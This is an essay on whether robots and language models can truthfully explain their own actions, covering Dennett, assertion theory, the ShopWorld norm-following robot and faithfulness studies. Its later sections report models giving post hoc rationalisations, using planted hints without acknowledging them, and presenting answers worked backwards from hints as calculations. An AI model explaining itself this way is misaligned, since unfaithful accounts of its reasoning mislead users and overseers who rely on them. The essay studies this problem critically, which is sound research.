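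The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". We assume that a thing has certain beliefs and goals, and expect it to do what would make sense given them. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes an early statement in which Dennett says the stance succeeds or fails pragmatically, whether or not the object really has beliefs. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that the descriptions pick out something real, although the early statement can make them sound like a useful fiction.

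For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, even if nobody has thought of that description. He illustrates this with a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture is nearly regular, it is shorter to say "ten black, then ten white, and so on" and list the exceptions. With enough noise, there are so many exceptions that this description is no longer shorter, and there is no pattern. Describing people in terms of beliefs and desires shortens the description far more. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at them, but nobody could work this out by tracing light into the eye and signals through the nerves.

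An observer who sees a care-home robot accompanying a resident to lunch might say "it's trying to get her to the dining room". From that description, the observer can predict that the robot will wait when she rests, steer her round a trolley and hold the lift door. Making the same predictions in terms of motor currents would take a far longer description. By Dennett's standard, the observer has described a real pattern, and the robot need not contain a written rule that produces it. Dennett compares such rules to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wing conforms to without representing them.

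One objection is that this standard is too permissive, since it seems to give thermostats beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes, as a remedy, that talk of beliefs and goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat seems to fail this condition, because a description of its switch already covers every case. The care-home robot comes closer to meeting it, because waiting, steering and holding a door are different movements whose common feature is that each gets the resident nearer to her lunch.

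A more serious objection is that the right behaviour could have the wrong cause. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a vast table of sensible conversations. Attributing beliefs to the machine would be a good way to predict its replies, but all the intelligence in them would belong to the people who filled in the table. A defender of Dennett can answer that no one could build such a table for anything longer than a brief conversation, so a real machine that keeps giving sensible answers to new questions must be organised differently. This answer works only if the predictions hold in new situations. A trolley on rails that leaves for the dining room at noon every day also fits the description "trying to get her to lunch" on most days, but it would still leave if she decided to stay in bed.

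Two descriptions can also predict behaviour about equally well. Dennett imagines two observers who describe the beliefs of a woman named Ella. Both accounts are reliable over the years, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. He holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes one account right, even after the event, because each observer can treat an occasional failure as noise. Similarly, one person might say that a robot on a pavement is trying to help pedestrians, and another that it is trying to avoid collisions. If someone drops a phone in the road, the two descriptions lead to different predictions, and the robot's behaviour will support one of them. If no such case ever arises, Dennett has to leave the question open, which is unsatisfying for someone the robot has hurt who wants to know what it was trying to do.

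### Useful fictions and mistakes

When an office worker says that the printer "wants" paper, everyone understands that the tray is empty. Nobody thinks the printer has a wish, so calling the remark false would be pedantic. Mallory (2023) gives a similar account of chatbots in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. According to Mallory, a chatbot's output has no literal meaning, but people treat it as meaningful within a game of make-believe and can learn real facts that way. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Someone who hears "The robot is trying to get her across" could similarly imagine a person with an aim and learn where the robot is likely to go.

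A good figure of speech usually has a plain equivalent, such as "the tray is empty" for the printer. But for the care-home robot, the equivalent would be something like "it does whatever will get her to the dining room, tries another way if the first is blocked, and stops if she changes her mind". That is very close to saying that it has the aim. Someone who still insists that the aim is fictional has to say what is missing, and might answer that people who try to do something usually mind if they fail. This is a good reason to treat "the robot cares" as make-believe, but a weaker reason to treat "the robot is trying" that way, since a bored clerk can try to find a file without minding whether it turns up.

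Others think that people who talk about machines in this way are wrong. Mallory sets out, in order to reject it, the simplest argument for this position on chatbots, which is that their output is meaningless, so people who find meaning in it are deluded. The equivalent argument for robots would be that they have no aims, so anyone who ascribes aims to them is mistaken. That would make it puzzling that these ascriptions so often predict what robots will do. Dennett points out that sailors off the coast of Maine do better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, and that the obvious explanation is that the chart is accurate.

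Guebara guessed that the patrol robot might need to see her face, and her guess failed to predict what it would do. Someone who thinks such ascriptions are mistaken can cite this as a case where they fail when it matters, but a view like Dennett's also counts her guess as false. Her experience is a reason to doubt what people say about robots they have just met, not to conclude that every robot lacks aims. Paul Churchland holds that a mature neuroscience will do away with beliefs and desires altogether, which would make it false to say that a robot is trying, or that a nurse is.

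The same verb can therefore be literal for one machine and figurative for another. "It's trying to help her" is probably literal, and could be true, when said of a robot whose behaviour follows a person's needs through many changes. If the machine is a trolley on rails, the sentence is a figure of speech when the speaker knows about the rails and a mistake when the speaker doesn't.

### When the robot is the one speaking

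A bystander who says "the robot is helping her across" is describing behaviour that other people can also watch, but when the robot says "I'm helping her across", its statement is part of the behaviour to be explained. One of McCarthy's tests for a good description of a machine's beliefs is that those beliefs should include whatever the machine appears to assert, unless the description also gives the machine a goal that involves lying.

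Suppose the care-home robot plays a recording of "I'm just trying to help" whenever its bumper registers a knock. An observer can predict when the recording will play from the bumper alone, and it will play after a collision with a lamp post as well as one with a resident. So there is no reason to ascribe to the robot a belief that it is trying to help. The rest of its behaviour may still justify saying that it *is* trying to help, in which case that description would be true and the recorded sentence would match it only by luck.

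### The sentence taken apart

A speaker who says "I" accepts being the one who acted, so a robot's "I" is wrong if a passer-by shoves the robot into someone or a hidden operator steers it there with a joystick. McCarthy would call a machine's output a deliberate action if different intentions in the machine would have led to a different output. He also distinguishes levels of self-awareness. At a fairly low level, a machine has a term for itself and treats itself as an object with a location. At higher levels, it treats itself as one actor among others, and then as something to which words like "believes" and "wants" apply. A robot can play a recording of the word "I" without any of this self-awareness. Winfield's robot comes closer to treating itself as an actor because it simulates its own next moves alongside those of the robots around it, and it does not need the word "I" to do so.

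"Trying" refers to a goal that can persist after an attempt fails. McCarthy gives the example of his own house, where it was too hot upstairs because a valve was stuck. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't, and it had no way to register that it had failed. McCarthy's household switched off the whole system, let the house cool and then warmed both floors together. The system was physically able to do the same but had no way to arrive at that solution. Both the controller and the household can be said to have tried, but only the household looked for another way when the first one failed.

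This difference matters most after an accident. Arnold and colleagues argue that without some explicit plan or concept of what a robot was attempting, nobody can tell whether it made a mistake, acted on a false belief or simply fumbled. A robot might drop a cup because its gripper slipped, or because it wrongly registered a request to let go. The cup breaks in both cases, but the explanation "I was trying to hand it to you" fits only the slip. If nothing in the robot distinguishes a cup in someone's hand from a cup on the floor, it is unclear what the robot was trying to do.

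The word "just" rules out other motives. People can seldom verify this about one another, but it is easy to check for some robots. Arnold and colleagues give their simulated shopping robot two objectives in logical notation, which are to leave the shop with as many items as possible and not to shoplift. The second has higher priority, so the robot will not steal, however many items it could gain. Anyone who reads the two objectives can see what else may have shaped its route. A robot with a learned policy has no such list. A delivery robot is also normally meant to arrive on time and earn its owner money. If it bumps someone because it was hurrying to a customer, "just" is false even if the delivery helps the customer.

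"I'm just trying to help" can also have a weaker meaning, "I wasn't trying to hurt you". In that sense it is true of almost any robot, including one that has no aim of helping anybody. A company could defend the sentence in the weaker sense while its customers take it to mean that the robot aims to help.

"Help" leaves open who is being helped, which may be a customer several streets away and not the listener.

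Finally, the robot says the sentence in answer to a complaint. If a child asks "What's that robot doing?", the answer "It's trying to help someone" informs the child. A woman who says "You've hit my foot" wants the robot to move, and perhaps wants someone to look at her foot. The reply "I'm just trying to help" presents the injury as a side effect of something good. It also implies that the speaker has understood her complaint, although a bumper detects only contact, not pain. If she keeps complaining, she may seem ungrateful, even though she never asked for help.

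### Whose claim is it?

Someone who used this sentence falsely to excuse themselves could be accused of lying. A robot can be accused in the same way only if it can assert things. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they serve to convey how things are. The speaker must also be open to sanctions from those it deals with, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. Butlin and Viebahn argue that language models with only their initial training fail the first requirement, and that models further trained to give correct or well-grounded answers may meet it but still fail the second.

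The recording fails the first requirement as far as the robot is concerned, since nothing in the robot connects the words with whether it was helping. A robot that chose its sentence by checking its current goals might pass, but it would probably still fail the second requirement. People can stop believing a robot or switch it off, but probably neither is a sanction for a machine that doesn't care about its reputation.

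Other philosophers set stricter conditions. Mallory reports an argument by Bernard Williams that only someone who could choose to speak insincerely can make a sincere assertion. Schlangen (2025) argues that assertion requires personhood, which language models lack, so chatbots produce only "loose talk". He also shows that someone who accepts this premise but thinks language models do assert could conclude that they are persons. So the premise can't settle the matter without separate evidence about either assertion or personhood. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, similarly doubt whether a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologise, and their doubts would also apply to the "I'm sorry" in the sample sentence.

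Words can matter to a reader even if no one meant anything by them. Leighton gives the example of a note with the words "It's raining", written absent-mindedly with no wish to tell anyone anything. A passer-by can still read it and fetch an umbrella. Leighton adds that the people who build and deploy language models have communicative intentions, which the models' output may convey. Butlin and Viebahn similarly note that people can use AI systems to generate "proxy assertions", which are made on a person's behalf.

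On this account, the company that recorded the sentence made the claim, much as a shop makes the claim on its "wet floor" sign. With the pronoun changed to fit the company as speaker, it has told the injured woman "our robot was just trying to help you". That is a factual claim by people who could have checked it, since they know how the robot works and know about the deliveries.

It is harder to say who is making the claim when a language model composes the robot's explanation on the spot. Perhaps nobody at the company has read it, and the company's only instruction was to be polite to bystanders. It would be odd to say that the company asserted those exact words, just as a zoo does not assert what its parrot says. But if the parrot keeps telling visitors that the gate is safe to climb, the zoo ought to move the parrot or put up a notice. A company that lets a model explain its robot's actions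 has less excuse than the zoo, because it chose the model to give explanations and expects people to rely on them.

### How literally people mean it

People readily describe even simple things in terms of motives. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly as people who chased, fought or hid from one another. The students knew they were watching shapes, so their stories do not show that they believed a triangle had motives.

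A 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom suggested that people begin to sort moving figures into helpers and hinderers in infancy. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill. One figure pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both figures, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. But a later replication by 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in its analysis, found no such preference. About 49% of those who watched the climber chose the helper, roughly what chance would produce. Infants might still notice helping without preferring helpers, but the original result is no longer good evidence that they sort figures this way.

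In 2022 Sam Thellman and colleagues reviewed 155 studies of how people attribute mental states to robots. People tended to attribute mental states to robots more than to computers but less than to other humans. Some findings conflicted because some studies relied on what people said when asked and others on their behaviour or brain activity.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* measured indirectly whether people attribute human mental capacities to robots. The researchers showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a one-armed Toyota machine, which scored about 10 out of 100 for human likeness; Nao, a small humanoid that scored 46; and Nadine, which looks like a woman and scored 97. Each participant read about ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect from it for each one, which gave 1,800 explanations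 in all. The researchers classed 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot as attributing human mental capacities to it, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human likeness was weak (0.18).

These percentages probably overstate how many people literally attributed a mind to the robot, because the researchers classified explanations generously. They counted "To keep the plant healthy" as attributing a desire, though the same words could describe the purpose of a watering timer, and "The fridge was empty" as attributing perception. Only four explanations mentioned the robot's feelings, and two mentioned a choice between alternatives. When participants wrote three words to describe their robot, "useful", "helpful" or similar words came up 29 times for the Toyota machine, 19 times for Nao and 20 times for Nadine. The difference was not statistically significant,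 but it is no evidence that people call a robot helpful because it seems to have a mind.

In an earlier experiment that the paper discusses, people who were asked directly attributed mental capacities only to robots that looked fairly human. The researchers suggest that people may spontaneously perceive a mind in a robot but hesitate to attribute one when they stop to think. Participants may instead have been using ordinary words as shorthand and given their real opinion when asked. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody asked the participants what they had meant. Researchers could tell participants in a follow-up that a timer made the robot water the plant, then ask whether they wanted to take back "the robot wants to look after it". People who had meant it literally should be more willing to take it back.

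The participants also sat at a screen with nothing at stake. Someone in an emergency may, like Guebara, act on an attribution without deciding whether it is literal. Designers therefore can't assume that everyone who hears "I'm just trying to help" will take it figuratively.

### Three speakers and step 1

Step 1 applies best to designers. Arnold and colleagues consider a designer who explains a robot's actions as "helping people cross the street" and ask in what sense the designer means it. The designer might mean that the company trained the robot for that purpose, or that the robot itself has and uses a representation of helping. Both claims are about what led to the behaviour, which the designer is in a position to know. Step 1 therefore holds for designers, as long as guidance includes guidance by a purpose and can come through training.

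A bystander who says "the robot is helping her across" asserts that the robot is making the crossing easier, and perhaps that it is responding to her. The bystander would probably take the remark back on learning that the robot was following a fixed route and had not detected her. But the remark does not commit the bystander to any view about whether a norm guided the robot, and it would not be false just because the robot had no representation of a norm.

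The robot's own sentence is a stronger claim than either of the others because it adds "I", "trying" and "just", but the robot may be unable to assert it. So "whoever gives a norm-laden explanation" in step 1 cannot simply refer to the robot. Moving the responsibility to the people behind the robot repairs the step. Whoever has a robot explain itself with "I'm just trying to help" invites listeners to believe that an aim of helping guided its actions. That is enough for step 3, because the invitation can be unfounded even if the robot has asserted nothing.

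## When a robot's explanation matches how it decided

An aim of helping can explain a robot's action only if the aim partly caused it. A passer-by who hears the robot's explanation cannot tell whether it did, but engineers sometimes can, if they know what to look for.

### Causes, purposes and norms

Arnold and colleagues hold that a social robot's explanations should be accurate about causes, purposes and norms. Suppose a hospital robot turns round halfway down a corridor. A causal explanation would be that its camera detected a wet floor. A purposive explanation would add that it is still taking blood samples to the laboratory, by another route. A justificatory explanation would cite a rule against crossing wet floors while carrying glass but, despite its name, would not have to show that the detour was a good idea.

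They use an old example from the philosophy of science to show why prediction is not enough. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun above the horizon can work out the height of a flagpole from its shadow:

height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun)

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, an eight-metre shadow means an eight-metre pole, because the tangent of 45 degrees is 1. We can calculate either length from the other, but only the pole's height causes the shadow's length. Arnold and colleagues compare a robot's architecture to the pole and its behaviour to the shadow.

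A similar mistake is easy to make with robots. A care-home robot might slow down on carpet because its wheels grip differently there. The residents' rooms have carpet and the corridors do not, so when the company trains a second program to explain the robot's behaviour, that program finds that the robot slows down near residents. The explanation "It slows down out of consideration for the residents" would predict the robot's speed very well, but it would fail if somebody carpeted a storeroom, because the robot would slow down there even with no residents nearby.

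An explanation that cites a purpose also implies what the robot would have done in other situations. A robot that went to a corner of the room to look for a ball should have gone to the opposite corner if someone had put the ball there. Citing a norm can change how people see a bad result, because the robot may have caused damage that looks reckless in order to avoid something worse.

### What would have happened otherwise

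A faithful explanation reports what produced the action. The usual test is to ask whether the robot would have acted differently if the cited reason had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. If so, the reason made a difference. A post hoc rationalisation fails this test because it gives a plausible reason, constructed after the action, that made no difference to what the robot did.

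*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure for language models. The researchers give a model a sentence saying that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model labels this generous. They then insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the label changes and leave it out if the label stays the same. The procedure tests only the factor the researchers thought of inserting, so an explanation can pass while omitting another factor that affected the label.

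An explanation that cites a norm needs more than one such test. In Arnold and colleagues' example, the robot stays away from its charger because a child is in the way. Removing the child should send the robot to the charger, but a robot with a simple obstacle sensor would pass that test too. An engineer could then replace the child with an empty cardboard box that the robot can safely push aside. If the robot still waits, "I didn't want to hurt anyone" is probably a rationalisation. If it pushes the box, the engineer could run the robot in a simulator without its rule against hurting people and see whether it drives at the child.

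The test can also give the wrong answer when an action has two sufficient causes. If a robot stays out of an operating theatre both because of a rule and because it cannot open the door, removing the rule does not change what it does, even though the rule may be a real reason. The engineer has to open the door before removing the rule.

### Two rules in a shop

Arnold and colleagues built their simulated shopping robot to give faithful explanations. Its world, called ShopWorld, contains a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can pick up, put down and buy objects, and it can leave the shop. It has enough money for either object but not both. Its two rules are in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen at some time or at all times:

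∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)

∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

Here ∀x means "for every object", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". F means "at some point" and G means "always". The first rule tells the robot to end up outside the shop holding each object. The second forbids it ever to be outside holding an object it has not bought. The robot counts a separate violation for each object that breaks a rule, which gives its main options these scores:

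| Plan | Objects left behind | Objects stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave the watch | 1 | 0 |
| Buy the watch and leave the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Buy one object and steal the other | 0 | 1 |
| Steal both | 0 | 2 |
| Leave with nothing | 2 | 0 |

The rule against shoplifting has priority 1 and the rule about taking everything has priority 0, so the robot first rules out every plan that involves stealing. It then prefers leaving one object behind to leaving two. The two remaining plans are equally good, and Arnold and colleagues suppose the robot buys the glasses.

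This result depends on the priorities. Rules with the same priority trade off according to their weights, which are both 1 here. If the two rules had equal priority, stealing one object would be as bad as leaving one behind by the robot's rules, so they would give it no reason to choose one over the other.

### How the robot answers "why"

When someone asks the robot why it did or didn't do something, the program first checks whether the premise is true. If a person asks "Why didn't you buy anything?", the robot answers that it bought the glasses. If the premise is true, the program checks whether the robot could have done otherwise. If asked why it didn't buy everything, the robot answers that this was impossible, but it cannot yet explain that the obstacle was money.

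If the robot could have acted otherwise, the program finds the best plan that would have made the fact being asked about false, and compares that plan with what the robot did. For example, if a person asks why the robot did not leave while holding everything, it answers that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the person asks how it could have done so, the robot describes buying the watch and walking out with the glasses as well. When questioned further, it says which rule this would have broken and that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving the watch.

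The robot's answer about the glasses is more unusual. When someone asks why it bought them, it says that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. This means, in effect, that it had no particular reason to prefer the glasses to the watch.

The program constructs the alternative plan only after someone asks the question, so the explanation is post hoc in timing. It is still faithful, because the rules and priorities that ruled out stealing when the robot planned its trip also rule it out in the comparison. People can check this by asking the robot to suppose that a rule did not apply. Without the rule about taking everything, the robot says it would simply have left the shop. An engineer can go further by deleting the rule and running the program again.

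This accuracy depends on a very simple world. Arnold and colleagues assume the robot knows the complete state of the shop and exactly what each action will do. A robot on a real street would have to explain choices based on probabilities and mistaken beliefs. Their program also has no model of what the questioner already knows, and it accepts only questions phrased in certain ways.

### What readers made of the explanations

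*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) tested the robot's explanations on people recruited online. The 89 participants with usable data each read five written conversations with the robot. One version used the full system. A second gave vague answers written by the researchers, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." A third had the same content as the full system but inserted the logical formulas almost word for word, producing phrases like "eventually leave the store and holding the watch".

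Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, whether they understood how it made decisions, and whether they trusted its ability "to obey norms in a principled way". The version they read had a clear effect on all three ratings:

| Rating | Effect of the version | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | F(2, 86) = 14.26, p < .001 | 25% |
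| Mental model (how the robot decides) | F(2, 86) = 16.82, p < .001 | 28% |
| Trust | F(2, 86) = 5.70, p = .005 | 12% |

The full system did better than both alternatives on intelligibility and on the mental model. Participants also trusted it more than the version with raw formulas (p = .004). Its advantage in trust over the vague answers was not significant at the usual .05 level (p = .060). Kasenberg and colleagues overstate this last comparison when they conclude that the study confirmed their prediction that participants would trust the full system more than both alternatives.

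A more serious limitation is that no version was meant to give a false explanation. The vague answers were uninformative and the formulas were clumsy, but both were true to the robot's rules. The study therefore cannot show that people detect an unfaithful explanation or trust it less. A fourth group could have read fluent, detailed and false answers, such as that the robot left the watch because the strap looked worn. Participants who saw only the conversation could not have known that these answers were false. The mental-model rating also measured whether participants felt they understood the robot, not whether they could predict what it would do next.

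Some evidence suggests that "I'm just trying to help" would not even satisfy people, since helping is about as general a goal as a robot could cite. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people to rate explanations of puzzling behaviour by a kitchen robot, such as going to the dishwasher before it had collected the cups. Explanations that gave only a high-level goal scored 1.59 out of 5 for usefulness, while those that gave the key circumstances scored 4.38.

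### Could the shopping robot say it was helping?

The shopping robot lacks the representation of helping that Arnold and colleagues themselves require. Kasenberg and colleagues describe its first rule in English as buying everything the human wants, but the formula refers only to holding objects and leaving the shop. If the human found an old watch and no longer wanted a new one, neither of the robot's rules would change. If the shop also sold a vase the human didn't want, the robot would count leaving it behind as another failure.

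The robot helps by function, because its owner gave it the rules in order to get the glasses and the watch. It could truthfully say "I'm designed to help with shopping" but not "I'm trying to help you", because nothing in it registers what the owner wants or needs.

An engineer could make a better case for the sentence by changing the first rule:

∀x. F(leftStore ∧ (wanted(x) → holding(x)))

This tells the robot to leave the shop at some point, holding every object the owner wants. If the owner wants only the watch, the robot breaks the rule if it buys only the glasses, but not if it buys the watch. The robot would now be helping by aim in a narrow way, provided that the objects marked "wanted" change when the owner's wishes do. If an engineer marked every object in the shop as wanted, the new word would add nothing.

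The rule against shoplifting has a similar gap. It covers objects the robot is holding and has not bought, so it would treat a free sample as stolen and allow the robot to swap two price labels. It also does not represent anyone's demand that customers pay, although the 2019 definition of norm compliance requires this.

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues explain in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) that a person can add a rule to the robot by saying "you must" or remove one by saying "you may". New rules outrank old ones, so if the owner repeated the order to leave with everything, the robot would apparently start shoplifting. The researchers suggest restricting who can remove norms and making some moral norms permanent, but a community's demand that people pay is more than a hard-to-change setting.

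The robot can still truthfully say that it did not take the watch because it must not leave with things it has not bought, since that rule did stop it. It could not truthfully add that it was respecting what shopkeepers expect. An explicit rule lets us say accurately what guided the robot, but that statement may claim much less than a designer would like.

*Self-Explaining Social Robots* (2022) describes a Pepper robot that chooses its own behaviour based on built-in "needs" for such things as energy, certainty and social contact. It explains a decision by tracing the route the decision took through its components. If it told someone "I came over because I needed company", it might be reporting the right variable. But the word "needed" could still mislead a listener who didn't know that the need for company is a number in a program, much like the need for energy, which depends on the battery.

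### How well language models explain themselves

A robot that talks using a language model may have no list of rules to read out. The model can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, and researchers have tried to measure how often these explanations are true.

Arithmetic provides one of the clearest examples of an explanation that doesn't match how a model got its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer's rough size, another works out that the last digit is 5, and the two combine to give 95. But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school, adding the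 units and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, a robot could wrongly say that it stopped to help, because its training text is full of people who stopped for that reason. Claude's explanations are sometimes accurate. When it finds the square root of 0.64 step by step, its internal activity includes the step it describes, finding the square root of 64. But when given a harder problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes works backwards from the hint and presents the result as a calculation.

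Researchers commonly test whether a model's written reasoning matches how it decided by planting hints about the answer in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. In the other cases, by the counterfactual test, the written reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

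Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that such tests are becoming less informative because hints now sway newer models less often. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

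gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation cuts the model's error rate from 30% to 20%, a 33% reduction.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped the five models making predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. But about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicted wrongly. The average gain was only 6% for moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes, which is discouraging for anyone who wants machines to explain themselves by citing norms.

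In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle applied equally to both cases, so it does not explain why the choices differed. Each model answered each question only once, so the difference could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

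A high gain does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. The care-home explanation about consideration for residents would help anyone predict the robot's speed, as long as residents tended to be where there was carpet. Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from real records that differed in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic but preserves some of the correlations that can give a false explanation a high gain.

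Another way to test a stated reason is to supply what it says is missing and see whether the choice changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between several candidate answers and name what was missing from one they had rejected. If the reason was that a film's profile did not mention when the director died, Rastogi added a sentence giving a date and asked again. In one group of three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The result did not replicate in a second group of models, or in the original three when they had six options to choose from. About 32% of the specific reasons cited a gap that did not exist.

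The same method would work for a robot. If a robot says that it left a parcel outside because the door was locked, someone can unlock the door and send the robot again.

### Whether models can look inside themselves

A model might describe itself correctly without using information about anything inside itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to distinguish knowing one's own state directly, which philosophers call privileged access, from inferring it as an observer would. A hungry person simply feels hungry, while others have to go by what the person says or how they look. The paper describes a model that seemed to report one of its own internal settings but was relying on surface cues that any outsider could have used.

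Mayne and colleagues found a small sign of privileged access. They replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on the gain measure, where these models scored about 30% to 36%. So an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could have supplied most of the explanations' predictive value.

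In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection more directly by adding the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model while it was running. In some circumstances, models detected the addition and identified the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Imitation of human writing can't easily explain these identifications, since nothing in the text mentioned the concept.

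Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the text they were reading. A model that reports an injected concept may therefore be detecting that something is odd without recognising that the oddity is in its own internal states. In another kind of experiment, models had predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but Singh and colleagues matched their performance with simple programs given only the input.

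Reports about inner states can also depend on wording. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that describing a situation differently can change statements such as "I'm uncertain" even when the state they are supposed to describe stays the same. "I'm trying to help" is a statement of this kind. However, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work in which models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency when asked.

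These results give a designer little reason to rely on a language model's unaided account of why it did something. If a separate program controls the wheels, even a model with perfect introspection could not reliably explain why they stopped without a record of what that program registered and which rules or goals affected the movement. Given such a record, a model would not need introspection to explain the robot's behavior faithfully, and an engineer could check the explanation against the record.

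### People make up reasons too

Someone might object that it is unfair to require a robot to be right about why it chose something, because people can be wrong about their own reasons even when they are sincere. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Psychologists call this confabulation rather than lying because the participants believed what they said.

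The objection is a good reply to anyone who says that only a perfectly self-aware machine should explain itself. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) come close to this view in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*. They argue that systems without introspective access to their own functioning will inevitably fail to be transparent, and could be "deceptive" when they produce post hoc rationalisations. By the same reasoning, people would fail to be transparent much of the time.

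But a confabulated reason is still untrue, whether a person or a robot gives it. The experiments are a reason to be more careful with people's explanations, especially of choices where they might not notice what influenced them. They do not show that someone who says they took an umbrella because it was raining is usually wrong.

Engineers can delete a preference from the ShopWorld robot in a few minutes and see whether its choice changes, which nobody can do with a human shopper. A company that could check its robot's explanation but doesn't therefore has less excuse than a shopper who has no means of checking. People's stated reasons can also affect what they do later. A colleague who says she stayed late to help may have misjudged her motives, but she may feel bound to help next time because she said it. A robot's explanation does not affect its later behaviour unless someone has connected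 the two.

### Two true reasons

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead by leaving something out. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) imagines Alice asking a robot to fetch Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his laptop password. The robot has two reasons to refuse. It would be wrong to help her break into the laptop, and the robot's arms are too weak to lift the backpack. Alice may conclude that the robot could carry a backpack if it mentions only the first reason, or that a stronger robot would have helped her if it mentions only the second.

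The researchers showed 97 people videos in which someone asks a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, and the robot had been described as finding throwing nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine possible requests and chose the best of four refusals for each:

| Reason given in the refusal | Times chosen (of 291) |
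|---|---|
| The norm only | 132 |
| The norm and the robot's limited ability | 126 |
| The robot's limited ability only | 13 |
| Neither | 20 |

People almost always wanted the robot to mention the norm, but they split nearly evenly on whether it should also mention its ability. Their preferences did not depend on how wrong or difficult the request was. One participant objected that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted to know what the robot could do, in case they later asked it to throw something away. Hanson and colleagues had told everyone about the robot's abilities beforehand, so the study probably underestimates how useful that information would be to someone unfamiliar with the robot.

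People's preference for explanations that cite norms also gives designers an incentive to make robots cite a norm whenever one is available. If a robot has a rule against throwing coffee at people but refused to do so because the cup was out of reach, citing the rule would please more people but be less accurate.

Scheutz and colleagues built a working robot that explains itself by giving only the reason it treats as most important. They argue that brief answers are easier to take in and that full disclosure can leave people more confused. When a person tells the robot to walk backwards, it answers, "I cannot move back because I do not have rear sensors." The person says the area behind it is safe, but the robot refuses again because it does not trust the person. Its first answer was true, but it encouraged the person to offer an assurance the robot was never going to accept.

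Another of their robots has wheels instead of legs. When a person asks it to squat, it says that it does not know how. The person teaches it to raise its arms, crouch down, stand up and lower its arms. When the person asks again, it says that it does not know how to crouch down. Both times, the robot faithfully reports what is missing from its knowledge, but no amount of teaching would let it crouch, because it has no legs.

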